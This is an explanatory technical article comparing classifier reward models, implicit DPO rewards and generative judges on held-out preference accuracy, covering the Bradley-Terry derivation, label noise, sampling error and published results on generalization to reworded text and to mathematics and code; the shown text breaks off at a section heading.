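# Implicit DPO rewards, Bradley-Terry classifiers and generative judges compared on held-out preferences

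## The three kinds of preference judge and how they are scored

A preference judge is a model that predicts which of two responses to the same prompt people would prefer. Developers of large language models use these judges in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for training a model to give responses that people like. People can compare only a limited number of responses, so developers train a judge on a sample of their choices and use it to compare new responses. Developers also use judges to pick the best of several candidate answers, label further training data and compare finished models.

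Three kinds of preference judge are in common use. A classifier is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a score for each response. An implicit reward is a score computed from the probabilities of a model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that fits a language model to preference data without a separate classifier. A generative judge reads both responses and gives its verdict as text, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. All three can start from the same language model and learn from the same data, so they can be compared by how often each picks the preferred response on pairs left out of training.

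### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The data are preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt x and two responses, one of which an annotator preferred. The annotator may be a person or another language model. Below, A is the preferred response and B is the other, which most papers call "chosen" and "rejected".

Learning from pairs takes an assumption about how choices relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on ranking by paired comparison. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out this way. Every item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that it beats another item is its share of their combined strength. If each strength is written as e to the power r, where the score r can be any real number, the share becomes

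P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both does not change it.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain what the Bradley-Terry model implies about annotators. Each response has a fixed utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's utility and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. The model therefore allows annotators to disagree about the same pair of responses.

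They also ask why the Bradley-Terry model works on preference data. It is classically used to rank players who meet many times. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two chatbots, had about 1.7 million votes on 130 chatbots, enough to estimate one score for each. In preference data each response usually appears in a single comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, well short of the order of N log N needed to estimate a separate score for each response. Regression addresses this shortage by using a neural network to compute every score from the text. Each comparison then also gives information about similar pairs, and the network can score responses that have never been compared.

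To train the network, developers minimise the negative log-likelihood of the annotators' choices. For one pair the Bradley-Terry loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

averaged over the dataset. A pair with equal scores adds 0.69 to the total before averaging. If A leads by 0.5 the figure is 0.47, and if A trails by 0.5 it is 0.97.

### Classifiers

The classifier, also called an explicit or scalar reward model, is the simplest application of this loss. A developer takes a language model already trained to follow instructions and adds a linear layer (a "head") on top of its final transformer layer. The network processes the prompt and one response, producing a hidden representation h at the last token, a vector that encodes the text. The head is a vector u of the same length, and the score is their inner product, r(x, y) = u · h. Training adjusts both the head and the network beneath it.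 According to Lambert, developers most commonly train for one pass over the data, because more passes risk overfitting.

A classifier scores each response separately, so the order of the responses doesn't affect their scores. Its rankings also can't form a cycle, with A ranked above B, B above C and C above A, because the scores are numbers and numbers always have an order.

### Implicit rewards

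In standard RLHF, a developer first trains a classifier on preference pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce responses that the classifier scores highly. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that a single training stage on the preference pairs can replace both stages, and that the resulting model defines its own reward.

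The derivation starts from the reinforcement learning objective. The model π should maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model, the frozen starting model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of π have moved from those of π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

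The optimal model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r(x, y)/β), which favors high-reward responses, then divides by the partition function Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response y. Computing it is impractical because the sum covers every string the model could write.

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

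r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. A and B answer the same prompt, so it appears once in each of their rewards and disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log [π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β log [π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)].

Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss yields the DPO loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β log [π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)] ).

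The logarithms inside the brackets are essential. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) omits them from the printed loss but includes them in the formula for the reward.

The implicit reward of a response is β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], the part that remains after Z(x) cancels. It measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. A language model's log-probability for a response is a sum over tokens (the words and word fragments it reads and writes), so *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, computes the implicit reward by adding up the token-by-token differences in log-probability between the DPO model and its reference model, which requires both models. At test time β does not affect which response is preferred, because it multiplies both rewards by the same positive number. *Rejected Dialects*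 (2025), a study of dialect bias in reward models, leaves β out and compares the log ratios directly. β does matter in training, because it affects the model that the loss produces.

In principle, dropping Z(x) does not limit the rankings an implicit reward can represent. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that for any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model there is a language model whose implicit reward ranks the responses to each prompt identically. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) stress that a classifier and an implicit reward can share the same starting model, data and loss, and differ only in how they compute r. It is therefore surprising that implicit rewards have tended to generalize less well than classifiers.

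### Generative judges

A generative judge is a language model prompted with the user's question, both responses and some guidance on what to value. One widely used prompt, written for the chat evaluation MT-Bench, includes instructions to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to ignore the order and length of the answers, and to finish with a letter for the first response, the second or a tie. An ordinary chat model can do this without preference training, but developers can also train it on preference pairs, as they do a classifier.

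Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, distinguish two forms of generative judge. An answer-only judge gives its verdict immediately, as a single token that stands for one of the two responses. The probabilities it assigns to the two possible tokens are its estimate of the preference. Training is ordinary next-token prediction with the annotator's choice as the correct token.

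A reasoning judge writes an analysis before its verdict. It is harder to train because preference datasets record which response won but seldom why. Mahan and colleagues try several ways of supplying the missing reasoning. In one, a model is shown the correct verdict and writes a justification for it. In another, the judge generates its own reasoning, and training keeps only the samples that reached the right verdict. A variant of this also uses the failed samples, pairing reasoning that led to the right verdict with reasoning that led to the wrong one and applying the DPO loss to those pairs. The resulting judge is still generative, because its verdict comes from the text it writes rather than from an implicit DPO reward.

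The reasoning varies from one sample to the next, so the verdict can too. Lambert mentions the common remedy of setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model nearly always produces the same text. The alternative is to draw many samples and take a majority vote. Mahan and colleagues use 32 samples, and the share of votes also serves as a probability.

Generative judges model the comparison between responses directly, without assuming that each response has its own score. This approach is more general than Bradley-Terry but loses its guarantees, so a judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. An intermediate design shows the model one response, asks whether it is good, and takes the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. Razin and colleagues treat this design as related to the classifier, and their main conclusions about classifiers also hold for it.

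### One pair through all the judges

Suppose an annotator preferred A to B. A classifier scores A at 1.4 and B at 0.9. The difference is 0.5, and σ(0.5) is 0.62.

For the implicit reward, let β be 0.1. Suppose the DPO model assigns log-probabilities of −120 to A and −95 to B, and the reference model assigns −118 to A and −90 to B. The implicit reward is 0.1 × (−120 + 118) = −0.2 for A and 0.1 × (−95 + 90) = −0.5 for B, so A wins by 0.3.

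An answer-only judge might assign a probability of 0.54 to the token for A and 0.36 to the token for B, with the rest spread over other tokens. A reasoning judge might choose A in 20 of 32 samples.

| Judge | Output for A and B | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 1.4 and 0.9 | σ(0.5) = 0.62 |
| Implicit reward | −0.2 and −0.5 | σ(0.3) = 0.57 |
| Answer-only judge | 0.54 and 0.36 | 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60 |
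| Reasoning judge | 20 votes and 12 votes | 20 / 32 = 0.625 |

All of them choose A. The implicit reward favors A even though the DPO model assigns B a much higher log-probability (−95 against −120), because the reward measures the change from the reference model. Both responses have become less likely than they were under that model, but B has fallen more than A. The loss allows both to fall because it depends only on how the two changes compare.

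*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation. It defines δ as the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the other. The reference model has δ = −118 + 90 = −28 and the DPO model has δ = −120 + 95 = −25. Training has raised δ by 3, so the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, but δ is still negative, so the model is still more likely to write B than A. At the exact optimum, δ equals the reference model's value plus the true reward difference divided by β. With β at 0.1, A's true reward would therefore have to exceed B's by more than 2.8 for even the optimal model to give A the higher probability. Yang and colleagues consider this a flaw in DPO as a way of training models to write, but it is harmless in a judge if its user compares log ratios and not raw likelihoods.

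The probabilities in the table measure different things. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 0.62 is an estimate of how often annotators would choose A. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, checked such estimates for Anthropic's classifiers by grouping test pairs by score difference. Classifiers trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. A vote share of 0.625, by contrast, measures how consistently one judge reaches the same verdict. It is also noisy, because a judge that decided each of 32 votes by tossing a fair coin would give A at least 20 votes about 11% of the time.

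### Held-out accuracy

The standard measure is held-out accuracy, the share of preference pairs unseen in training on which the judge picks the response labelled as preferred. It ignores the probabilities and depends only on which response scores higher, so any rescaling that keeps the order of the two scores leaves it unchanged. Every judge in the table gets one point for the pair above, however narrow its margin. A judge that guesses at random scores 50%.

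Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a correct answer, so random guessing still scores 50% on average. Classifiers and implicit rewards produce finely graded numbers and seldom tie, but a generative judge with a tie option may use it often, and an even number of votes can split evenly. The way ties are counted can then change the score considerably. For example, a judge that is right on 60 pairs, wrong on 20 and tied on 20 scores 70% with half credit, 75% if the evaluator discards ties and 60% if ties count as errors.

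Generative judges read both responses in one prompt, so they may also favour a response because of its position. If the preferred response always came first in the test file, a judge that always answered "first" would score 100%. Shuffling the order would lower its score to 50%. Running every pair in both orders is more informative. Suppose the 32 votes above came from 16 samples in each order, with 13 votes for A when A came first and 7 when it came second. The total is still 20, but the judge would clearly pass a test that only put A first and fail one that only put A second.

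Accuracy on pairs is also a different measure from accuracy at picking the best response from a larger set, so the two should not be compared directly. On *RMGAP*, the classifier Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 70.0% on pairs but 49.2% at picking the best of several responses.

### The datasets and benchmarks

Two training sets and three test collections account for much of the evidence.

- UltraFeedback carries labels from a model. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, gathered 63,967 prompts, drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 language models, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 score them for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The scores yield about 340,000 pairs.

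- HH-RLHF carries labels from people. Crowdworkers talked with Anthropic's models and chose between two responses at each turn, picking the more helpful one in some conversations and the more harmful one in others, where their task was to provoke bad behaviour. Bai and colleagues report about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 of the adversarial kind. They left out ties and comparisons with the weakest expressed preference.

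- *RewardBench* (2024) is a set of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, across chat, reasoning and safety.

- *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a judge notices subtle errors in content and whether the style of a response sways it.

- PPE Correctness is half of a benchmark that the operators of Chatbot Arena describe in LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. It has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, from tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following (MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA, MBPP-Plus and IFEval) where a program can check the answer. The other half of PPE holds 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena.

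A test is in distribution when its pairs come from the same dataset as the training pairs, as when a judge is trained on one part of UltraFeedback and tested on another. It is out of distribution when the prompts, responses or subject differ systematically from those in training. Lin and colleagues separate a change of prompts from a change in the model that wrote the responses. Razin and colleagues instead separate token-level shifts, where paraphrase or translation changes a response's wording but not its meaning, from domain shifts, such as a move from general chat to mathematics or code. Whether a public benchmark is out of distribution for a judge depends on the judge's training data, which the benchmark's designers can't control for released models.

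### Label noise

A judge cannot reliably match labels that annotators themselves would not reproduce. If 62% of people prefer A to B, even a perfect judge, which always picks the majority's choice, will disagree with 38% of the labels on such pairs.

Bai and colleagues report that Anthropic researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF crowdworkers about 63% of the time on about 320 test pairs. They call this poor compared with similar projects, but suspect the sample was unrepresentative because their classifier was also several points less accurate on those pairs than on the full test set. They don't report how often the crowdworkers agreed with each other.

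If every pair has a right answer and both groups miss it independently at the same rate e, then 63% agreement means (1 − e)² + e² = 0.63, because the groups agree when both are right or both are wrong. This gives an error rate of about 24.5%, so a perfect judge would score about 75%. Noise also narrows the differences between judges. One that is truly right 90% of the time would score 70%, and one that is right 80% of the time would score 65%. The assumptions are crude, because some disagreement reflects taste rather than error, and a judge trained on crowdworkers' choices can raise its score by learning their shared habits. Still, the models that Lin and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF scored between 71% and 75% on its held-out pairs, so they may have had little room to improve.

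The agreement figures for UltraFeedback come from a study in which Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs, only 100 of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from other test sets. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with one another between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. These figures allow for ties, so chance is 33% and they are not comparable with the 63% for HH-RLHF. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority view 68.6% of the time. On this evidence, GPT-4 predicts one person's preference about as well as another person does. But held-out accuracy on UltraFeedback measures agreement with GPT-4, so a judge could score very highly while disagreeing with any particular reader on a large share of comparisons.

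PPE Correctness largely avoids the problem because a program checks the answers. However, it measures correctness, and people do not always prefer the correct answer.

### Sampling error

Even with perfect labels, a judge's measured accuracy has sampling error, because the test set is only a sample of the pairs it might face. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. At 75% accuracy on 200 pairs, this is about 3 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 69% to 81%. The standard error falls to about 1 point with 2,000 pairs and about 0.3 points with the 16,038 human votes in PPE. Accuracy estimates are therefore much less precise on small subsets of a benchmark than on the whole benchmark.

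If two judges are scored on separate sets of 200 pairs, each with a standard error of 3 points, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 4.2 points. Testing both on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose they disagree on 30 of the 200 pairs, and the first judge is right on 18 of those and the second on 12. The first judge leads by 3 points, with a standard error of 2.7, which is weak evidence that it is better.

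The formula also assumes that pairs are independent. The 81,760 responses in PPE Correctness could form a very large number of pairs, but they answer only 2,555 prompts. A judge that misinterprets one problem is likely to misrank many of its 32 responses, so the effective sample size is much closer to the number of prompts than to the number of pairs.

A judge's accuracy also varies with the random seed used in training, even when the design and data are identical. Lin and colleagues trained each model three times, and the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds ranged from 0.1 to 3.7 points. A larger test set does not reduce that spread, and a study that trains each judge only once cannot measure it.

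## Implicit rewards and classifiers trained on the same preferences

Lin and colleagues published the first systematic comparison of implicit rewards and classifiers trained on the same preferences, and Razin and colleagues ran another a year later. Both groups conclude that classifiers usually generalize better than implicit rewards. They disagree about whether classifiers are also more accurate in distribution, and about which of the two does better on mathematics and code. Yong Lin is an author of both papers, so their shared findings are not fully independent.

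### The two experiments

Lin and colleagues started with three instruction-following models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each on one of three datasets: UltraFeedback (about 100,000 pairs), HH-RLHF (115,000) or Arena (22,000), which contains votes cast on Chatbot Arena in the spring of 2023. They then tested every judge on held-out pairs from its own dataset, on the other two datasets, and on three more. GPT-4 ranked answers from several chatbots for Nectar, while people compared answers to questions from a Reddit forum for WebGPT and compared summaries for the third.

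Razin and colleagues used much less data and more models. They trained six instruction-following models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The in-distribution test was 200 held-out UltraFeedback pairs. For token-level shifts, they made three new versions of those 200 pairs by having OpenAI's GPT-4.1 paraphrase the responses, translate them into French or translate them into Spanish. For domain shifts, they used 200 pairs each from the mathematics and code parts of *RewardBench* and from RewardMATH, a set of preference pairs on mathematics problems. In a second round, they trained on 1,000 RewardMATH pairs and kept the same tests. With six models and three random seeds, each test set gave 18 comparisons.

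The training settings also differed.

| | Lin and colleagues | Razin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 22,000 to 115,000 | 2,000 (UltraFeedback) or 1,000 (RewardMATH) |
| Passes over the data | 1 for the classifier, 2 for DPO | 5 for both |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the classifier, 1 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ for both |
| β | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Lin and colleagues tuned each judge separately on UltraFeedback and reused those settings on the other datasets. A developer would do much the same, but the judges then differ in learning rate and number of passes over the training data as well as in how they compute the score. Razin and colleagues gave both judges the same settings and confirmed that both fitted the training pairs with over 99.3% accuracy. This better isolates the effect of how the score is computed, though shared settings may suit one judge more than the other. The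 pattern stayed the same when Razin and colleagues repeated the UltraFeedback experiment on the largest Llama model with higher and lower learning rates and values of β.

### Accuracy in distribution

Lin and colleagues report these average accuracies, in percent. The out-of-distribution columns average over the five datasets that each judge did not train on.

| Model | Training set | Classifier, in distribution | Implicit reward, in distribution | Classifier, out of distribution | Implicit reward, out of distribution |
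|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 64.1 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 79.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7 | 75.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 78.8 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
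| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6 | 81.7 | 69.2 | 66.4 |

In distribution the judges are level. Each leads in four rows and they tie in one, and their averages over all nine rows differ by less than 0.1 points. Counting individual runs, the classifier was ahead in 52.4% of comparisons. (That percentage fits 11 out of 21, although three models, three datasets and three seeds would make 27.)

Razin and colleagues found that classifiers averaged 75.2% accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and implicit rewards averaged 64.6%, with the classifier ahead in all 18 comparisons. Those comparisons are not independent, because they share the same 200 test pairs. But even if two judges disagreed on 40% of the pairs, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 4.4 points, so a gap of 10.6 points is unlikely to be due to the choice of test pairs. The RewardMATH runs provide little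 evidence about the gap, because both judges scored about 97% on held-out pairs, which left almost no room for a difference.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of dataset. On UltraFeedback alone, the classifiers of Lin and colleagues led by an average of 1.7 points, but the Arena and HH-RLHF runs cancelled this lead. The two papers still differ on nominally the same data, with a gap of 1.7 points in one and 10.6 in the other.

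Training-set size is the most obvious possible explanation. Lin and colleagues trained on about 50 times as many UltraFeedback pairs as Razin and colleagues, and their classifiers scored 2 to 7 points higher and their implicit rewards 10 to 17 points higher. The larger gain for implicit rewards would make sense if they need more data than classifiers to reach the same accuracy. This is only a conjecture, because the models and test pairs also differed, and neither group varied the number of training pairs while keeping everything else fixed.

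Other evidence suggests that dataset size can't be the whole explanation. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), a study of why reinforcement learning helps in preference training, independently compared a classifier with an implicit reward, using Pythia models and tens of thousands of human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Both judges started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same data. The classifier was consistently more accurate on held-out pairs over three seeds, so an in-distribution gap can appear even with plenty of data. The experiment also included a third judge, which scores a response by its log-probability without a reference model. Its accuracy fell between the classifier's and the implicit reward's, so both switching to token probabilities and adding a reference model seem to have reduced accuracy on this task.

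*D2PO* (2024), which predates both main papers, reports the opposite case, with little data and no gap. It presents a method for collecting new preferences while a model trains, and its appendix compares possible judges. Classifiers and DPO models trained on the same 1,600 examples reached similar accuracy on held-out pairs from the original distribution. However, the tasks were artificial. In one, the preferred response was the one with more distinct nouns. Both judges may find such a simple rule equally easy to learn.

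Tuning probably matters less than data. When Lin and colleagues tried different settings for Gemma-7B on UltraFeedback, the classifier's validation accuracy ranged from 80.0% to 81.4% and the implicit reward's from 78.1% to 80.5%. A poor choice of settings could therefore create or hide a gap of about 2 points, but not one of 10. The number of passes also made little difference. The implicit reward's accuracy was between 78.7% and 80.4% with three passes, and between 79.2% and 80.5% with two. By contrast, five passes over 2,000 pairs lead the judges to fit almost every training label, including the wrong ones. This may hurt implicit rewards more than classifiers, but nobody has tested it separately from the effect of dataset size.

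For a developer with tens of thousands of chat preferences, an implicit reward will probably score between 0 and about 3 points lower than a classifier in distribution. With only a couple of thousand pairs, the gap could be much larger.

### Other preference datasets and reworded responses

The classifier is more accurate than the implicit reward out of distribution in every row of the table above, by 1.0 to 4.9 points. Lin and colleagues found it more accurate in 95.2% of individual runs, and reported that the implicit reward was 3 points less accurate on average and 7 points less at most. The clearest case is Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, where the implicit reward was 3.6 points more accurate than the classifier in distribution but 2.0 points less accurate out of distribution. Someone choosing between the two with a validation set drawn from the training data would have picked the implicit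 reward, which generalized worse.

The classifier's lead is small compared with the accuracy both judges lose outside their training distribution. Averaged over the nine rows, the classifier falls from 76.6% to 66.3%, and the implicit reward falls from 76.7% to 63.5%. Replacing the implicit reward with a classifier recovers only about a fifth of that 13.2-point loss.

The gap between the classifier and the implicit reward also depends on the pair of datasets. In Lin and colleagues' results for Gemma-2B, the classifier did better on 11 of the 15 combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set. After training on UltraFeedback, it led on all five test sets, by 1.2 points on HH-RLHF and by 4.9 on WebGPT. After training on HH-RLHF, it led by almost 5 points on both Nectar and Arena but trailed by 1.3 on summaries. After training on Arena, it trailed by about a point on both UltraFeedback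 and Nectar.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the implicit reward degrades most when both prompts and responses change a lot, and holds up when one chat dataset replaces another, as with Arena and Nectar. The evidence for this is thin. Nectar takes some of its prompts from HH-RLHF, yet the implicit reward trained on HH-RLHF did particularly badly on Nectar, so sharing some prompts was evidently not enough to prevent this.

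Two further tests used Gemma-2B. The first changed only the prompts, training on comparisons of Reddit summaries and testing on summaries of news articles judged by the same annotators. The second changed only the responses, keeping the UltraFeedback prompts and collecting new responses from two versions of Llama-3-8B, one of which had been through several rounds of DPO. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs by the procedure used for UltraFeedback. The classifier was more accurate in both tests. These tests are better controlled than the comparisons between whole datasets because they hold the source of the labels fixed, but they cover only one small model.

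Razin and colleagues also changed the responses while keeping the prompts fixed, by paraphrasing and translating them, and here the two papers' results agree. The next table gives Razin and colleagues' accuracies in percent, averaged over models and seeds. It includes an answer-only judge they trained on the same pairs, which we discuss at the end of this section.

| Test set | Classifier, UltraFeedback-trained | Implicit reward, UltraFeedback-trained | Answer-only judge, UltraFeedback-trained | Classifier, RewardMATH-trained | Implicit reward, RewardMATH-trained | Answer-only judge, RewardMATH-trained |
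|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 71.4 | 48.7 | 47.5 | 54.0 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 66.7 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 66.0 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 55.2 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 67.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 54.8 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 56.5 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| *RewardBench*, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 49.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 | 91.8 |
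| *RewardBench*, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 78.6 | 60.4 | 74.0 | 64.5 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the classifier averaged 66.5% on the three reworded versions and the implicit reward averaged 60.2%. The classifier scored higher in every comparison on paraphrases, 89% of those in Spanish and 72% of those in French.

Razin and colleagues describe implicit rewards as less robust to token-level shifts. The implicit reward was less accurate under these shifts, but the classifier fell further from its in-distribution score, by 8.7 points against 4.4. On paraphrases the two fell by nearly the same amount (6.5 and 6.7 points), and in translation the classifier fell much further. The implicit reward was already less accurate on the original test pairs. Razin and colleagues explain this by treating those pairs as a mild token-level shift too, since they resemble the training pairs in meaning but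 use different words. On that view, the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording lowers its score on all four versions.

Paraphrasing could also have made the labels less reliable. Razin and colleagues read 40 of the paraphrases and judged that 39 had kept their meaning, and a second model flagged 9 of the 400 as doubtful. But GPT-4 chose between the original responses and may have based some of its choices on fluency or style, which paraphrasing with a single model would even out. That would lower every judge's score, so it would affect the size of the drops more than the judges' ranking.

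The appendix to *D2PO* examines a related problem, in which responses change because the model writing them is still training. The experiment gave each judge 5 or 50 newly labelled pairs and tested it on 250 more from the same stage of training or a slightly later one. With 50 new pairs, the classifiers scored between 55% and 62% across three tasks, and the implicit rewards between 41% and 56.5%. The implicit rewards' scores had changed by half a point at most, perhaps because they adapt slowly or just because they needed a higher learning rate. The figures are noisy, with one classifier rising from 43% to 57% after five new pairs, and the paper calls the result initial and not conclusive.

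*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also had each judge pick the best of several newly written summaries. The judges ranked in the same order by the quality of their picks as by held-out accuracy, with the classifier first and the implicit reward last. Across all these studies, the classifier usually performs better when the text changes but the task stays broadly the same.

### Mathematics and code

The two main papers report conflicting results under domain shift. After training on UltraFeedback, the classifiers of Razin and colleagues averaged 62.1% and their implicit rewards 72.0%, but the gap varied by test set. On RewardMATH the two were nearly equal, at 59.4% and 59.3%. On the code part of RewardBench the implicit reward led by 7.6 points, and it matched or beat the classifier in all 18 comparisons. On the mathematics part it led by 22.4 points, with the classifier barely above chance.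 Most of the implicit reward's average advantage comes from the 200 pairs in that mathematics part.

Lin and colleagues also tested Gemma-2B models on *RewardBench*, whose reasoning category consists of the same mathematics and code subsets. After training on UltraFeedback, the classifier scored 83.0% in that category and the implicit reward 71.7%, the reverse of what Razin and colleagues found. The classifier also scored higher after training on HH-RLHF, by 70.3% to 65.0%. After training on Arena, the implicit reward scored higher, by 73.6% to 62.0%, which was enough to put it ahead on the whole benchmark (60.1% against 56.3%). Lin and colleagues call the Arena result surprising and say that reasoning needs further study, since none of their training sets was designed to teach it.

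The conflict is narrower than the papers' conclusions suggest. Lin and colleagues mostly use "out of distribution" to mean a move to another collection of chat, question-answering or summary preferences, where the labels record what a person or GPT-4 liked. Razin and colleagues' tests of domain shift used mathematics and code, where an answer can be wrong. The results conflict only on *RewardBench* reasoning after training on UltraFeedback. For that comparison, Razin and colleagues tested a wider range of models, while Lin and colleagues used a more realistic amount of training data but tested only one model and gave no figure for the spread between seeds.

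After training on RewardMATH, both judges averaged close to chance under domain shift, at 50.5% for the classifier and 51.7% for the implicit reward, but the averages again obscure differences between domains. On code, the implicit reward scored 74.0% and the classifier 60.4%. On the four chat test sets, both scored below 50%, which means that what they had learned from mathematics pairs made them slightly more likely to prefer the wrong chat response.

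Razin and colleagues count the mathematics part of *RewardBench* as a token-level shift for judges trained on RewardMATH, because the subject is the same. The classifier scored 98.8% on it and the implicit reward 51.5%. But the problems and solutions are new and come from another source, so they differ from the training data far more than a paraphrase would. This result is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of wording than the results on the UltraFeedback rewrites.

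It also casts doubt on the implicit reward's success on mathematics after chat training. An implicit reward trained on general chat got 73.7% of these mathematics pairs right, and one trained on mathematics got 51.5%. If the first had been detecting mathematical errors, a thousand examples of correct and incorrect mathematics should not have removed the ability. The classifier's jump from 51.3% to 98.8% also looks odd, because models this small are not expert checkers of mathematics. Probably the preferred and rejected solutions differ in some regular way that has little to do with correctness, and each judge learns to favour one side of that difference or the other, depending on its training. Length is one candidate, because an implicit reward is a sum over tokens and can easily favour shorter or longer answers. This is a guess, and testing it would take pairs matched for length and format.

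Neither judge has a dependable advantage on an unfamiliar subject. Razin and colleagues say that implicit rewards perform comparably or better under domain shift, but leave open whether they consistently win in some cases. A developer who needs a judge for mathematics or code would learn more from a few hundred labelled pairs in that subject than from the average result in either paper.

### An answer-only judge trained on the same pairs

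Razin and colleagues also trained generative judges from the same six models, on the same pairs and with the same settings as the classifiers, so their study compares all three kinds of judge on the same data. The generative judges use the answer-only design, which scores one response at a time by the probability of "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct.

In distribution, the generative judge scored 71.4% on UltraFeedback, compared with 75.2% for the classifier and 64.6% for the implicit reward. On reworded responses, it averaged 66.6% and the classifier 66.5%. The judge was 2.0 points behind the classifier on paraphrases and slightly ahead in both translations. Rewording therefore lowered the judge's score by about 5 points and the classifier's by almost 9. Differences of a point or two on 200 pairs mean little, but the judge was clearly better than the implicit reward on paraphrases,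 leading in all 18 comparisons.

The generative judge's results on other subjects resemble the classifier's. After UltraFeedback training, it was at chance on the mathematics part of *RewardBench*, where the implicit reward scored higher every time, and it trailed the implicit reward on code by 4.4 points. After RewardMATH training, it reached 91.8% on the *RewardBench* mathematics pairs, well below the classifier but 40 points above the implicit reward. It was also the only one of the three to stay above 50% on chat, though its 53% to 55% accuracy would be of little use.

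The comparison probably understates how well an answer-only judge can perform on chat preferences. The question "Is the answer correct?" suits a mathematics solution better than two acceptable replies to a request for advice. The judge also never saw the two responses side by side, as most generative judges do, and it ran on settings chosen for a different design.

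## Why implicit rewards depend on wording

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the gap that Lin and colleagues measured between classifiers and implicit rewards. An early one was that an implicit reward has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues argue instead that training an implicit reward changes the probabilities of particular tokens, so the reward generalises poorly to answers that say the same thing in other words. Their explanation has better support, although the difficulty of writing may partly explain why implicit rewards do badly with little data.

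### Writing good answers and recognising them

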